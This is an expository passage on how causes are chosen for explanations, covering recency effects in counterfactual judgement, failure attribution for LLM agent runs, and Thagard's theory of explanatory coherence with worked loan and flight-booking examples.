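In *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, Quillien, O'Neill and Henne estimated how stability changes with order, using data that Thanawala and Erb published in 2024. The data came from two experiments with a story about a shipping facility. Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt. Brad turns on a scanner that would block the package because it lacks the right label. Clara unplugs the scanner, and the package arrives. Philosophers call this double prevention, because Clara prevents something that would have prevented the outcome. The experiments presented the three actions in four different orders, and the order affected the extent to which people judged Anna and Clara to be causes.

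Quillien and colleagues estimated separate stabilities for the first, second and third events, without requiring them to fall over time. The best estimates were .92 (95% interval .83 to .97), .71 (.62 to .79) and .17 (.07 to .31). The intervals do not overlap, so the order is clear. On these estimates, people imagining alternatives would leave the first action unchanged 92% of the time and the last only 17% of the time.

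They then compared this model with two others:

| Model | Assumption about timing | Correlation with average judgements | Shortfall in predictive score (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Each position has its own stability | .88 | – |
| Plain bias | Equal stabilities, with a direct bonus for later events | .81 | 10.0 (6.5) |
| Primacy | Stability cannot fall for later events | .64 | 25.9 (8.4) |

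The predictive score estimates how well a model predicts ratings left out of the fitting, so it compares the models more fairly than the correlations do. The data count clearly against the primacy model. The advantage over a plain bias towards recent events is modest, at about one and a half standard errors.

That advantage comes largely from one of the four orders, in which Anna acts first, Clara second and Brad last. A plain recency bonus predicts that participants will favour Clara over Anna, but they favoured Anna. The full model predicts this preference because Brad's action is the most recent and therefore the easiest to imagine not happening. If Brad never turns on the scanner, the package arrives whatever Clara does, so her action is only weakly correlated with its arrival.

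This explanation rests on only eight average judgements about a single story. Quillien and colleagues also inferred the stabilities from the causal judgements that the model is meant to explain, instead of separately measuring which events people had imagined going differently.

### The three loans under different rules

The model shows why the lender's decision rule matters when choosing which loan to cite. The illustration below uses invented inputs, and no one has tested it on borrowers. It assumes that the loans are independent, that the oldest, middle and newest have stabilities of .9, .6 and .2, and that each has a prior probability of .5. The applicant then still has the oldest loan in 95% of imagined worlds, the middle one in 80% and the newest in 60%.

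| The lender refuses anyone with | Share of imagined worlds with a refusal | Oldest loan | Middle loan | Newest loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three loans | 45.6% | .21 | .46 | .75 |
| At least one of them | 99.6% | .28 | .13 | .08 |
| At least two of them | 89.8% | .32 | .54 | .37 |

The first row shows the original example, in which repaying any one loan would lift the refusal. If *p* is the chance that a loan remains and *q* is the chance of refusal, the loan's strength under this rule is the square root of (1 − p)/p × q/(1 − q). For the newest loan, that is the square root of (.4/.6) × (.456/.544), or about .75. The two older loans nearly always remain, so whether the lender refuses her depends mostly on the newest.

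Under the second rule, one loan is enough for a refusal. Imagining the newest loan away makes almost no difference, because at least one of the others nearly always remains. All three loans have low strengths for this reason, and the oldest has the highest. Under the third rule, a refusal takes two loans. The oldest is usually one of them, so either of the other two is normally enough to complete the pair. The middle loan is the more stable of those two and has the highest strength. A different loan therefore seems the natural cause under each of the three rules, although the loans and their dates are the same.

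"Crediting causality" matches the effect size model on the first two rules. If each loan has a 50% chance of existing, the chance of refusal under the first rule starts at 12.5% and rises to 25%, 50% and 100% as the loans are added from oldest to newest, so the newest adds the most. Under the second rule, the chance starts at 87.5% and the oldest loan raises it to 100%. Under the third, the oldest loan raises it from 50% to 75%, the middle one raises it to 100%, and the newest adds nothing. The oldest and middle loans therefore tie, whereas the effect size model ranks the middle one clearly higher and still gives the newest some weight.

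No experiment has tested that disagreement with events ordered in time, but Quillien and Lucas tested a similar rule using events with different probabilities. In their story, a player drew from three boxes of 20 balls, which held 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls, and needed at least two coloured balls to win. The player drew three coloured balls. The 191 participants in the main analysis rated the draw from the box with 10 as most causal, at an average of 6.52 on a nine-point scale. The least likely draw averaged 5.52 and the most likely 5.12.

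In a companion experiment, the player missed the easiest draw, so she needed both of the others. Participants now gave the least likely draw a higher average rating (7.65) than the middle one (6.36). The effect size model's predictions correlated at .99 with the average ratings in the two experiments, although there were only five averages. The predictions of a rival model, which combines how necessary and how sufficient an event was, correlated at only .67. These results make the third row of the loan table more believable, but they concern how likely the events were rather than when they happened.

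The strengths also depend on the inputs. With the stabilities from the shipping story, the newest loan remains strongest under the first rule and the oldest under the second. Under the third, the middle loan still leads, but the other two are almost equal at .32. Changing a prior can have a much larger effect. Suppose nearly every applicant has a loan like the newest one, giving it a prior of .95. People resampling it would nearly always put it back. Under the first rule, its strength falls from .75 to about .34, while the middle loan's rises to .82. Chronology as the Fact Sheets state it would still favour the newest loan, because its date has not changed.

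The model also predicts averages better than individual judgements. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another, then asked each student for 56 judgements. Predictions from the stability version of the model correlated at about .95 with the students' average ratings of causes, but when the correlation was calculated separately for each student, it averaged only .73. The students' estimated stabilities ranged from about zero to above .75, and a model that ignored what had actually happened was the best fit for about a fifth of the students.

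The model also underestimated how much credit the students gave to a distal hormone, one that worked through another hormone, when all four were present. Rehder and colleagues did not vary the timing of events, so their results don't show whether individuals also differ in how readily they imagine recent events going differently. If they do, two applicants with the same loans and the same lender could each find it natural to blame a different loan.

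## Choosing which moment to cite when an AI system acts over time

An AI agent, a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, leaves a longer record of causes than the applicant's three loans, and its earlier actions affect later ones. Suppose a customer emails an AI travel assistant to ask for a flight on "03/04", meaning 3 April. The assistant opens the email and misreads the date as 4 March (step 2). It then opens a booking site, searches for flights on 4 March (step 4), compares prices and buys a ticket for that day (step 6). When the customer asks why she has the wrong flight, the assistant could truthfully cite step 2, step 4 or step 6.

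### Turning a record into an explanation

To answer her, a system needs a record of what the assistant saw and did. It then has to test which events the outcome depended on, usually by changing one event and working out whether the outcome would change too. The price comparison at step 5 fails this test, because a different choice there would only have led to a different ticket for the same wrong day. Steps 2, 4 and 6 pass if the assistant would have acted sensibly after the correction. If it had searched for 3 April but still had 4 March in its notes, it might have changed the search back and bought the wrong ticket anyway.

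The system then uses chronology to choose which of the remaining events to report. Here that would select step 6, giving the explanation "You have the wrong flight because the assistant bought a ticket for 4 March." This is true but tells the customer little she didn't know. It also makes the purchase look faulty, though it was correct for the date the assistant had recorded.

A system can also favor recent events unintentionally, before it composes an explanation. An assistant that keeps only its last four steps to save memory will have lost step 2 by the time the customer asks. A method that traces causes back a fixed distance may stop before reaching step 2. These losses are worse than omitting step 2 from the final answer, because the system can no longer supply it if the customer asks a follow-up question. The system may even present the search as the start of the problem.

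### Early work on game-playing agents

Some of the first research on explaining agents over time concerned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Madumal and colleagues first studied how people explain such agents. Thirty people recruited online watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations of the agents' behaviour. Participants most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game. References to time came third, usually to something the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers. But participants had to predict the agent's next action on the same page, which may have encouraged them to think ahead.

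Psychologists use "distal" for causes further back, but Madumal and colleagues use it for a future action that the current action makes possible. Their method therefore pairs an immediate reason, taken from the present state of the game, with an action still to come. It works as follows:

1. During training, the system records the state of the game and the agent's action at each step.
2. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests, learns to predict the agent's actions from these records. The tests that lead to an action become candidate reasons for it.
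3. A causal graph, which the researchers drew by hand, removes candidates with no causal link to the action.
4. A neural network suited to sequences predicts which later action the current one will enable.

The resulting explanation might be that the agent is training a marine because it has fewer than the optimal 18 units, and that doing so will let it attack to destroy more enemy units and buildings. These reasons come from the decision tree, which only approximates the agent. In six test environments, the tree predicted between 68% and 97% of the agent's actions.

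Ninety people took part in the user study. Each saw one scenario without explanations, one with causal explanations from an earlier method, and one with the new distal explanations. They predicted the agent's next action in the adversarial and rescue scenarios. In the collaborative scenario, they chose their own next action to help the agent. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | Distal explanation |
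|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 50% or 53% (the paper gives both) | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations reliably beat no explanation in every scenario, but reliably beat causal explanations only in the collaborative one. Ratings followed a similar pattern. In the collaborative scenario, distal explanations received the top mark for completeness in 40% of ratings, compared with 20% for causal explanations. Someone working alongside an agent benefits from knowing what it plans to do next, so much of the improvement may have come from advance notice. The study provides little evidence about chronology, because participants were never asked to choose between an older and a newer cause.

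### Tracing causes back through time

Later methods start from the outcome and trace its causes backwards. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025), by Rödling, Zečević and colleagues, does this with a tree that branches from the outcome to its direct causes, and then to their causes. The running example is a patient called Hans, who has poor mobility. Without time, the explanation would be that his mobility is poor because his health is poor, mostly due to his age, although his nutrition is good. With time, the explanation can also cite his health or mobility at an earlier date. The choice between "because" and "although" depends on whether each value is high or low for the population and whether its effect runs in the direction of the outcome.

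The designer sets a maximum depth, K, for the tree. If K is 1, the tree lists the direct causes of the outcome and their causes, then stops. For the wrong flight, this tree would include the purchase and the search but not the misread date. A depth limit keeps explanations short, but it also favors events near the outcome before anyone has compared their importance.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the influence of past events fades. In the artificial data on patients like Hans, each new value gets 60% of its weight from the previous step. Through this carry-over alone, a value from five steps earlier contributes only about 8% (0.6⁵). Recent events matter more here, so cutting off the distant past loses little information. In the flight example, the date's influence doesn't fade, because the assistant copies the date unchanged from step 2 to step 6. The same depth limit could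 therefore be harmless for Hans but hide the main cause from the customer.

Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, define a cause by the smallest changes to a run's actions that would have prevented the outcome. They illustrate this with a Dutch auction, in which the price falls at every step until somebody bids. Bidder 2 bids at the second step and wins, while Bidder 1 waits until the third and loses. Bidder 1 would have won by bidding at the first step, and might have won by bidding at the second if the system had broken the tie in his favour. The cause of his loss is therefore that he bid at neither step. An explanation that cited only the second step, because it was more recent, would give him the less reliable way to win.

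The number of missed chances also has no fixed limit, since every extra idle step at the start of the auction adds another. Bidder 1 may not be able to work out the cause himself. If he sees only his own bids, he can't distinguish this auction from one in which Bidder 2 bid at the first step, when bidding at the second would have been too late. Showing him the other bids would solve this, but it would reduce the other bidders' privacy.

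### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Since 2025, many researchers have studied failures of agents built on large language models, the kind of system that would run the travel assistant. Their aim is to find the step where a run went wrong, and they usually prefer the earliest suitable step to the latest. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the problem its standard definition. Take a failed run, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the later steps proceed correctly. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error. When a run has several, they choose the earliest:

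t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0 }

Here τ is the original run, τₜ is the run with the mistake at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. For the wrong flight, the formula selects step 2. Correcting the search or the purchase would also have saved the run, so if those steps also count as mistakes, the formula breaks the tie by selecting the earliest, whereas chronology favors the most recent. This choice is a convention, though a reasonable one for people who repair systems. *DCFA* (2026), which proposes a method for finding these errors, describes the decisive error as the most actionable point for repair.

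It is debatable whether steps 4 and 6 were mistakes. The assistant believed the customer wanted 4 March, so it was right to search for that day. *CoLFA* (2026) instructs a language model to judge each action by the information available at that step, and by that standard the search was probably not a mistake. The case for calling the purchase a mistake is stronger, because the assistant could have reread the email before spending the customer's money.

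The earliest decisive error may not be the first error. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 failed runs and found 381 errors, including one critical error per run. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205 (62%), 104 lasted until the end, and 22 were never repaired but affected nothing. An explanation could easily name a symptom if it cites the latest error, or something the agent had already fixed if it cites the first.

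Even among errors that had lasting effects, time order alone can't determine which one to blame. Qi and colleagues describe an agent that fixes an error only after using more than half of its run. That error should be blamed for a later failure only if the wasted steps plausibly kept the agent from avoiding the failure. Their method therefore uses a language model to weigh the remaining candidates instead of automatically picking the earliest.

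Other methods build a preference for early causes into the search. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) has a model reread the same run several times. On its third pass, the model checks whether a later step fixed each candidate mistake and whether an unbroken causal path connects the mistake to the failure. It may then change its answer only to an earlier cause, and only if an exact quotation supports the change. This guards against stopping at a symptom, but a model that settles on too early a step cannot switch to a later one.

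### How accurate the methods are

Zhang and colleagues tested language models on Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the failures, which took each of them between 23 and 31 hours, and they were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Newer models do better, though they still miss most errors in longer runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the following shares of correct steps on the same benchmark, where short runs average nine steps and long ones average 29.

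| Model | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

The ranking on long runs means little. Every score in it is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests that the test set had only 28 runs. If so, only four runs separate the best model from the worst. Accuracy is lower on very long runs. In the coding runs that Qi and colleagues collected, which average about 120 steps, the best of seven models given simple instructions found the critical step 17.4% of the time. Qi and colleagues' own method found it 24.4% of the time.

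In some of these failures, the model may detect the right step but fail to give it in its answer. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the right step in 28.6% of the long runs, while the model's own answers were right in 7.1% at best.

Near misses are common. *DeFA* (2026) reports that, on Who&When, judges that read a run one step at a time named the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases, but came within three steps of it in about 60%. Coming within three steps is less useful than it sounds, partly because many of the runs have ten steps or fewer. A judge that blamed the travel assistant's search at step 4 would be only two steps out, but an engineer who followed it would inspect search code that worked properly.

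### What the accuracy figures measure

A simple recency rule sometimes appears to work very well. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step, without reading the run, was correct 67% to 96% of the time. They trace this to the way benchmarks assign labels. In most of the failures they studied, the agent gave up while it could still have reached the goal. No single step had ruined these runs, so the benchmarks by convention put the label at the point where the agent stopped.

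They also replayed the runs to find the first action after which success was no longer possible. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such an action, and on failures with a confirmed decisive step, the last-step rule did about as well as chance. So the high scores are poor evidence for citing recent events. They may also hide the risk, described in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), that a check of the last few steps misses an early bad decision whose effects show only many steps later.

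Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by creating the errors themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), the 12,326 failures in a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, come from inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the error made the run fail. This gives stronger evidence about what caused each failure, but the insertion can leave traces that reveal where the error is. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one group of 311 runs the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these labels scored just as high, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Models without that training scored lower but lost at most 9 points.

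There may also be no single right moment to cite. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. Much of the disagreement came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. An expert who expects an agent to search the web first will fault a different step from one who thinks it could reasonably start by writing code. The paper therefore ranks steps by the share of experts who blame them, and argues that tests with one correct answer per run make language models look worse at identifying these steps than they are.

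### Which step to give to whom

The three steps in the flight example are useful to different people, because each person can act on different information. The customer first needs to know about step 6, the purchase, because she has to cancel or change it. If she asks why it happened, the useful answer is step 2, where the assistant read "03/04" as 4 March. Knowing that, she can write the month in words next time, whereas she can't do anything with step 4.

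An engineer should start with step 2, the earliest point at which a correction would have made the run succeed. Changing how the assistant reads dates would prevent the same mistake for other customers. But a later repair is sometimes better. Showing the customer the full date at step 6, before payment, would catch this misreading and other errors, such as a customer typing the wrong day. The engineer may want both changes, but would only think of the second by looking beyond the decisive error.

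An investigator, such as a regulator handling complaints about wrong bookings, needs the whole sequence to establish where the error began, how it reached the purchase, and who could have stopped it. For her, the missing check before payment may matter more than the misreading, especially if the company knew that its customers wrote dates in different formats. If experts disagree about which step was at fault, she should record the disagreement instead of accepting one answer.

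These assignments are based on what each person could do with the information, and user studies might show that real customers want something else. The assignments still show why a single rule about time is a poor guide. Always citing the latest step would answer the customer's first question but fail the engineer, while always citing the earliest would help the engineer but leave the customer's question unanswered.

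### When recency only breaks a tie

Citing the most recent cause does the least harm when the candidate causes have equal weight. In the three-loan case, citing the newest loan doesn't overstate its effect, as long as the explanation mentions that the other two count equally.

The most recent cause can be the wrong one to cite when the weights differ. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of at least 600. An applicant would have 640 points, but she loses 60 for a payment she missed two years ago and 5 for a credit card she opened last month, which leaves her with 575. A designer who chose the most recent deduction would cite the card. But removing that deduction would only raise her score to 580, which is still too low, while removing the one for the missed payment would raise it to 635. The card did lower her score, but citing it would misreport why she was refused and could lead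 her to close the card for nothing.

In the flight example, steps 4 and 6 passed on an error that began at step 2, whereas the loans are independent of one another. Correcting any one of the three steps would have saved the booking, so a simple test might wrongly rate them as equal and pick the most recent. Before treating causes as tied, a system has to check whether some of them only passed on the effects of others.

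The system should therefore consider chronology last, after measuring how much each cause mattered and how the causes depend on one another. These measurements are often estimates, so a designer could treat causes as tied when the difference between them is smaller than the likely error, and prefer the newest only then. The rule would then apply much less often than its entry in the Fact Sheets suggests.

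It is uncertain whether users of AI systems would want explanations to cite the newest cause even then. The StarCraft study is the only one of these works to report users' ratings of different explanations, and it compared explanations with and without a planned future action. The failure benchmarks compare a model's answer with expert labels or inserted errors, which measures whether the model found the right step, not whether a customer would find it natural for an explanation to cite that step. A direct test would show people the same decision with several equally important causes, vary only which cause the explanation cites, and measure which explanation they prefer and what they wrongly conclude about the other causes.

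## How people judge whether an explanation fits what they believe

Coherence matters when people decide whether to accept an explanation. Researchers use the word for several kinds of agreement, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

### Three things called coherence

Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her three loans take up too much of her income to afford a fourth. The explanation is internally coherent if its parts fit together. They would not if the lender also said that her repayments were only 2% of her income. The explanation is coherent with her beliefs if she already thinks that lenders worry about existing debt. It can also agree or disagree with explanations given at other times. If the lender told her last month that it pays no attention to other loans, she will notice the conflict.

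Sokol and Flach's checklist entry on coherence covers the second kind, agreement with the explainee's beliefs. *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, by Dix, Turchi and colleagues, covers the third. It starts from what people expect of one another. If a man says he prefers sausages to poultry, his friends expect him to choose sausages the next time he is offered both.

Dix and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can break this expectation even though its model has not changed. A later decision may contradict an earlier explanation, as when someone praises a Fiat 500 for being small and then says he would like a Humvee. Or the decisions may agree while the reasons differ, as when he likes a blue Fiat because it is small and a blue Mini because it is blue. Neither conflict proves an explanation wrong. He may want a small car only because parking is difficult at work. A lender's model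 could refuse one applicant because of her loans and another because of his income, and both explanations could be sound.

A system can point out an apparent conflict between explanations or explain it. It can also use past explanations as constraints when it retrains its model. The most drastic option that Dix and colleagues describe is to turn each past explanation into a rule and use it instead of the model in similar cases. This keeps the explanations consistent by changing the decisions, so a poor reason given once could continue to affect new cases.

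Once the applicant has accepted one explanation, it becomes part of what she believes about the lender, and she will check whether the next explanation agrees with it.

### Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence

The philosopher Paul Thagard published his theory of explanatory coherence in 1989 to describe how people, especially scientists, choose between competing hypotheses. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives a revised list of seven principles. In plain words, they are:

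1. Symmetry: if one proposition coheres with another, the second coheres equally with the first.
2. Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with one another. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker each of these connections is.
3. Analogy: if two similar hypotheses explain two similar facts, the hypotheses support each other.
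4. Data priority: reports of observations have some credibility of their own, although people can still reject them.
5. Contradiction: propositions that contradict each other do not cohere.
6. Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same fact count as rivals, unless one helps to explain the other or they work together in an explanation.
7. Acceptability: how acceptable a proposition is depends on its coherence with all the others. A hypothesis loses acceptability if it explains only a little of the relevant evidence and most of the rest remains unexplained.

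Competition was not in the original theory. Thagard's example of competition is the extinction of the dinosaurs. A meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have contributed, but scientists generally treat them as conflicting explanations.

The three loans explain the refusal together, so they are not rivals in this sense. By the second principle, they cohere with one another and with the refusal, but each connection is weaker than it would be if one loan were enough. Nothing in the principles refers to time, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the newest loan. Coherence and chronology are therefore independent, and a designer who satisfies one may not have satisfied the other.

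Philosophers disagree about whether coherence is a separate merit of an explanation. Mackonis (2013), in *Inference to the best explanation, coherence and other explanatory virtues*, argues that it should be equated with explanatory power as a whole and derived from unification, depth and simplicity. Listing it beside those qualities would make the account circular. In Thagard's theory, too, coherence depends partly on how much a hypothesis explains and how few assumptions it needs. In Sokol and Flach's sense, by contrast, coherence depends on the listener.

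### Two rival hypotheses in ECHO

Thagard implemented the theory in a program called ECHO. Each proposition is a node in a network, with an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). Coherence between two propositions becomes a positive link, and conflict or competition becomes a negative one. A special evidence node, whose activation is always 1, has a positive link to every observation. All other nodes normally start at 0. The program then updates them in rounds:

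aⱼ(t + 1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − d) + netⱼ(1 − aⱼ(t)) if netⱼ > 0

aⱼ(t + 1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − d) + netⱼ(aⱼ(t) + 1) otherwise

Here aⱼ(t) is the activation of node j in round t, and d is a decay rate that pulls every activation towards 0. The net input, netⱼ, is the sum of the linked nodes' activations, each multiplied by the weight of its link. The last term in each line shrinks as a node's activation approaches 1 or −1, which keeps activations within those limits. By default, positive links have a weight of .04, negative links have a weight of −.06, and the decay rate is .05.

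Imagine that the applicant does not yet know why the lender refused her. She knows that it refused her this month, when she had three loans, and that it also refused a neighbour with three loans. She also knows that it accepted her last year, when she had two loans and lived at the same address. One hypothesis is that the lender refuses anyone with three loans, which explains all three observations. The other is that the lender stopped lending in her district this year, which explains both refusals and is compatible with last year's acceptance but does not explain it.

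The two hypotheses compete, so a negative link joins them. In the first round, each observation rises to .04. In the second, the loan hypothesis receives input from three observations and rises to .0048, while the district hypothesis receives input from two and rises to .0032. The gap then widens, partly because the stronger hypothesis suppresses the weaker one. The first column of figures in the table shows the values at which the network settles.

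| Proposition | No prior belief | Belief treated as an observation | Belief held with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender refuses anyone with three loans | .52 | .46 | .42 |
| The lender stopped lending in her district | .24 | .46 | .56 |
| The lender accepted her last year | .55 | .54 | .53 |

Suppose the applicant has the same observations as before but already believes that lenders avoid poor districts like hers. This belief would explain the district hypothesis, so a positive link joins them. If the belief has the same standing as an observation, it exactly offsets the one fact that only the loan hypothesis explains, and the two hypotheses tie at .46. If she is so sure of the belief that its activation stays at 1, the district hypothesis wins by .56 to .42.

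The belief also lowers the activation of the observation that the lender accepted her last year. It falls from .55 to .53 because the hypothesis that explains the observation has become weaker. The change is tiny, but it shows how, in this network, a conclusion can affect the credibility of the evidence for it.

These numbers depend on the settings. Thagard ran most of the main examples 1,000 times with different values, then chose the defaults because they tend to make networks settle quickly. ECHO performed well as long as positive links were weak relative to negative ones. Too much positive activation could make a network oscillate without settling. A network's stability is not evidence that people weigh propositions in the same way.

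### Experiments on what people find convincing

Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested several of Thagard's principles on people in 1993. In one of their stories, a woman feels tired, has gained weight and has an upset stomach. A viral infection such as mononucleosis could explain the tiredness, a lack of exercise could explain the weight gain, and a stomach bug could explain the upset stomach. Pregnancy could explain all three. Participants preferred pregnancy to the three separate causes combined, as Thagard's theory predicts for an explanation that covers more with fewer assumptions.

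Participants may instead have chosen pregnancy because it is more likely than three unrelated problems at the same time. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes later experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which participants diagnosed invented diseases in aliens. These participants generally favoured simpler explanations, but when they had information about probabilities, they chose the more probable explanation even if it was more complex.

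Researchers have also questioned whether ECHO is the right model of these judgements. In one set of simulations, a feedforward network, in which activation runs in only one direction, did better than the version of ECHO that Read and Marcus-Newhall used. A variant called WanderECHO, which updates nodes at random according to the strength of their links, matched human judgements better than the standard program. The experiments therefore support some of Thagard's principles more strongly than they support the update equation.

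In 2017, Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues studied how people judge everyday explanations. They took eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and chose three answers to each. After exclusions, 235 people in the United States each read one answer, rated how good it was, and then rated it on 20 other attributes, including internal coherence ("how well the parts of the explanation fit together") and external coherence (how well it fit with what the reader already knew).

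Internal coherence had a correlation of .82 with judged quality, compared with .47 for external coherence. When a single analysis included both, the figure for internal coherence was still .73, but external coherence fell to .21 and was no longer statistically significant. At first sight, this weakens the case for the Fact Sheets' recommendation, because the external coherence they recommend added little once internal coherence was taken into account.

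However, the study's design could have hidden the importance of fit with a reader's beliefs. The researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 24 answers, and only about ten people had read each one. If an answer fitted one reader's beliefs and contradicted another's, averaging would cancel much of the difference. The results therefore show which answers people found good on average, but are less useful for explaining why one reader accepts an answer that another rejects, which designers need to know to personalise explanations. The study also measured only correlations, so it can't show that improving internal coherence would make an answer seem better.

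Zemla's team also found that people rated complex answers more highly, contrary to Read and Marcus-Newhall's finding. The team checked this with 90 people and six new questions. Each question had two explanations that cited different mechanisms and a third that joined them. Of the 90 participants, 75 gave the joined explanations higher ratings on average than the single ones. The joined explanation scored reliably higher than the better single one for only three of the six questions, but it never scored lower than either.

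Ulrike Hahn, writing in the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, finds this less surprising if explanations also serve as arguments. Two reasons can make a stronger case than one, so it can be rational to find them more convincing. But participants may also have assumed that the reasons were true. One explanation for China's growing population cited a fall in the death rate, although the death rate had risen slightly since the one-child policy began. Participants still rated the combined explanation above the average of its parts. The ratings measured plausibility, so they can't show whether readers would have noticed an unsound explanation.

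A theory that Blom and colleagues attribute to Johnson and colleagues may reconcile the two sets of findings. It holds that people use simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it accounts well for the evidence. They also favour simplicity more for physical systems than for social ones, and many of the questions from Reddit were about society.

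### An AI system's chain of reasoning

Blom and colleagues tested explanations derived from Consensus, a logic-based program that can infer, for example, that a ship is fishing illegally. The program produces a trace of every inference it made, which is too detailed for most users. The researchers wrote three rules that each remove one type of information from the trace, then applied them in order to create increasingly simple explanations. Each version contained only information that had contributed to the program's conclusion.

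The researchers showed the explanations to 123 members of the public and five industry experts, using examples from maritime patrol and weather prediction. Participants generally preferred the more complex versions but wanted the low-level logical steps removed. Their satisfaction depended on whether the relationships among the causes were consistent, and the researchers concluded that a system should keep the information that makes those relationships clear. Participants gave lower ratings when an explanation included common sense or unnecessary background. The experts did not need background they already knew.

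This preprint is closer to an AI user's situation than the studies of symptoms or Reddit posts, but it mainly concerns internal coherence. The exception is its finding that participants' background knowledge affected which causes were worth stating, even when stating them would not have contradicted anything. Five experts are too few to establish how much experts and the public differ.

Together, these three studies support making the parts of an explanation fit together. They give weaker evidence that people rate an explanation higher when it agrees with their own beliefs, because none of them first measured participants' beliefs about the topic and then varied whether the explanation agreed with those beliefs.

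### Why prior beliefs should count

It is often reasonable to prefer explanations that fit one's beliefs, even though this can look like prejudice. Suppose a lender's system refuses an applicant and lists three loans as the reason. If she knows that she has never borrowed money, she is right to doubt the explanation, because she has good evidence against it.

Bayes' theorem states how much a prior belief should count:

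P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H), the prior, is the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence, and it reflects what a person has learned so far. P(E | H) is the probability of the new evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of that evidence. A person who ignored the prior would discard earlier evidence every time they heard a new explanation.

Few people could do this calculation for a large set of beliefs. Thagard considers a network of 143 propositions representing the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy. Translating it into one common type of probabilistic network would require 45,348 conditional probabilities, even before accounting for competing hypotheses, and only 469 of them could come directly from ECHO's links. He therefore regards ECHO as an efficient approximation to probabilistic reasoning. Judging an explanation by how well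 it fits could be a similar shortcut for people, and how well the shortcut works would depend on the beliefs they start with.

The lender's explanation shows what difference those beliefs make. Suppose that 80% of refusals like the applicant's come from a limit on loans and the other 20% from a ban on lending in her district. The lender cites the loans in 90% of the refusals caused by the limit and in 30% of those caused by the ban, perhaps because the ban would be embarrassing to admit. A broker who knows the market starts with an accurate prior of 80% for the loan limit, while the applicant mistakenly starts with 10%. The loan limit is the actual reason for her refusal.

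| Probability given to the loan limit | Broker | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 80% | 10% |
| After the lender cites the loans | 92% | 25% |
| After the lender accepts another neighbour who has one loan | 99% | 75% |

For the broker, the second figure is (.8 × .9) / (.8 × .9 + .2 × .3), or about 92%. For the applicant, it is (.1 × .9) / (.1 × .9 + .9 × .3), or 25%. The explanation is three times as likely if the loan limit is the reason, so both triple their odds that it is. The broker finds the explanation coherent and believes it. The applicant finds it incoherent and still thinks it is probably false, even though it is true, because she weighed it correctly but started from a mistaken prior.

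The last row adds a fact that the applicant can accept without trusting the lender. This month the lender accepted someone else from her district, who has one loan. If that acceptance is 90% likely under the loan limit and 10% likely under the ban, the odds in favor of the loan limit rise ninefold, and she now gives this true explanation a probability of 75%. A mistaken prior makes her slower to accept the truth, but she can still reach it as long as she gives new evidence its proper weight.

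An accurate prior does not fully protect the broker either. In about 8% of the cases where this lender cites loans, the real reason is the ban. The broker will usually believe those explanations too, because they fit his accurate beliefs about lending in general.

### When fit becomes confirmation bias

Confirmation bias begins when a person's beliefs affect how she treats the evidence as well as where she starts. Suppose the applicant dismisses the accepted neighbour as an exception, though she would have taken a refusal as proof of the ban. Her probability then stays at 25% instead of rising to 75%. Her prior and the facts are the same as before, so her wrong conclusion comes from how she reasons.

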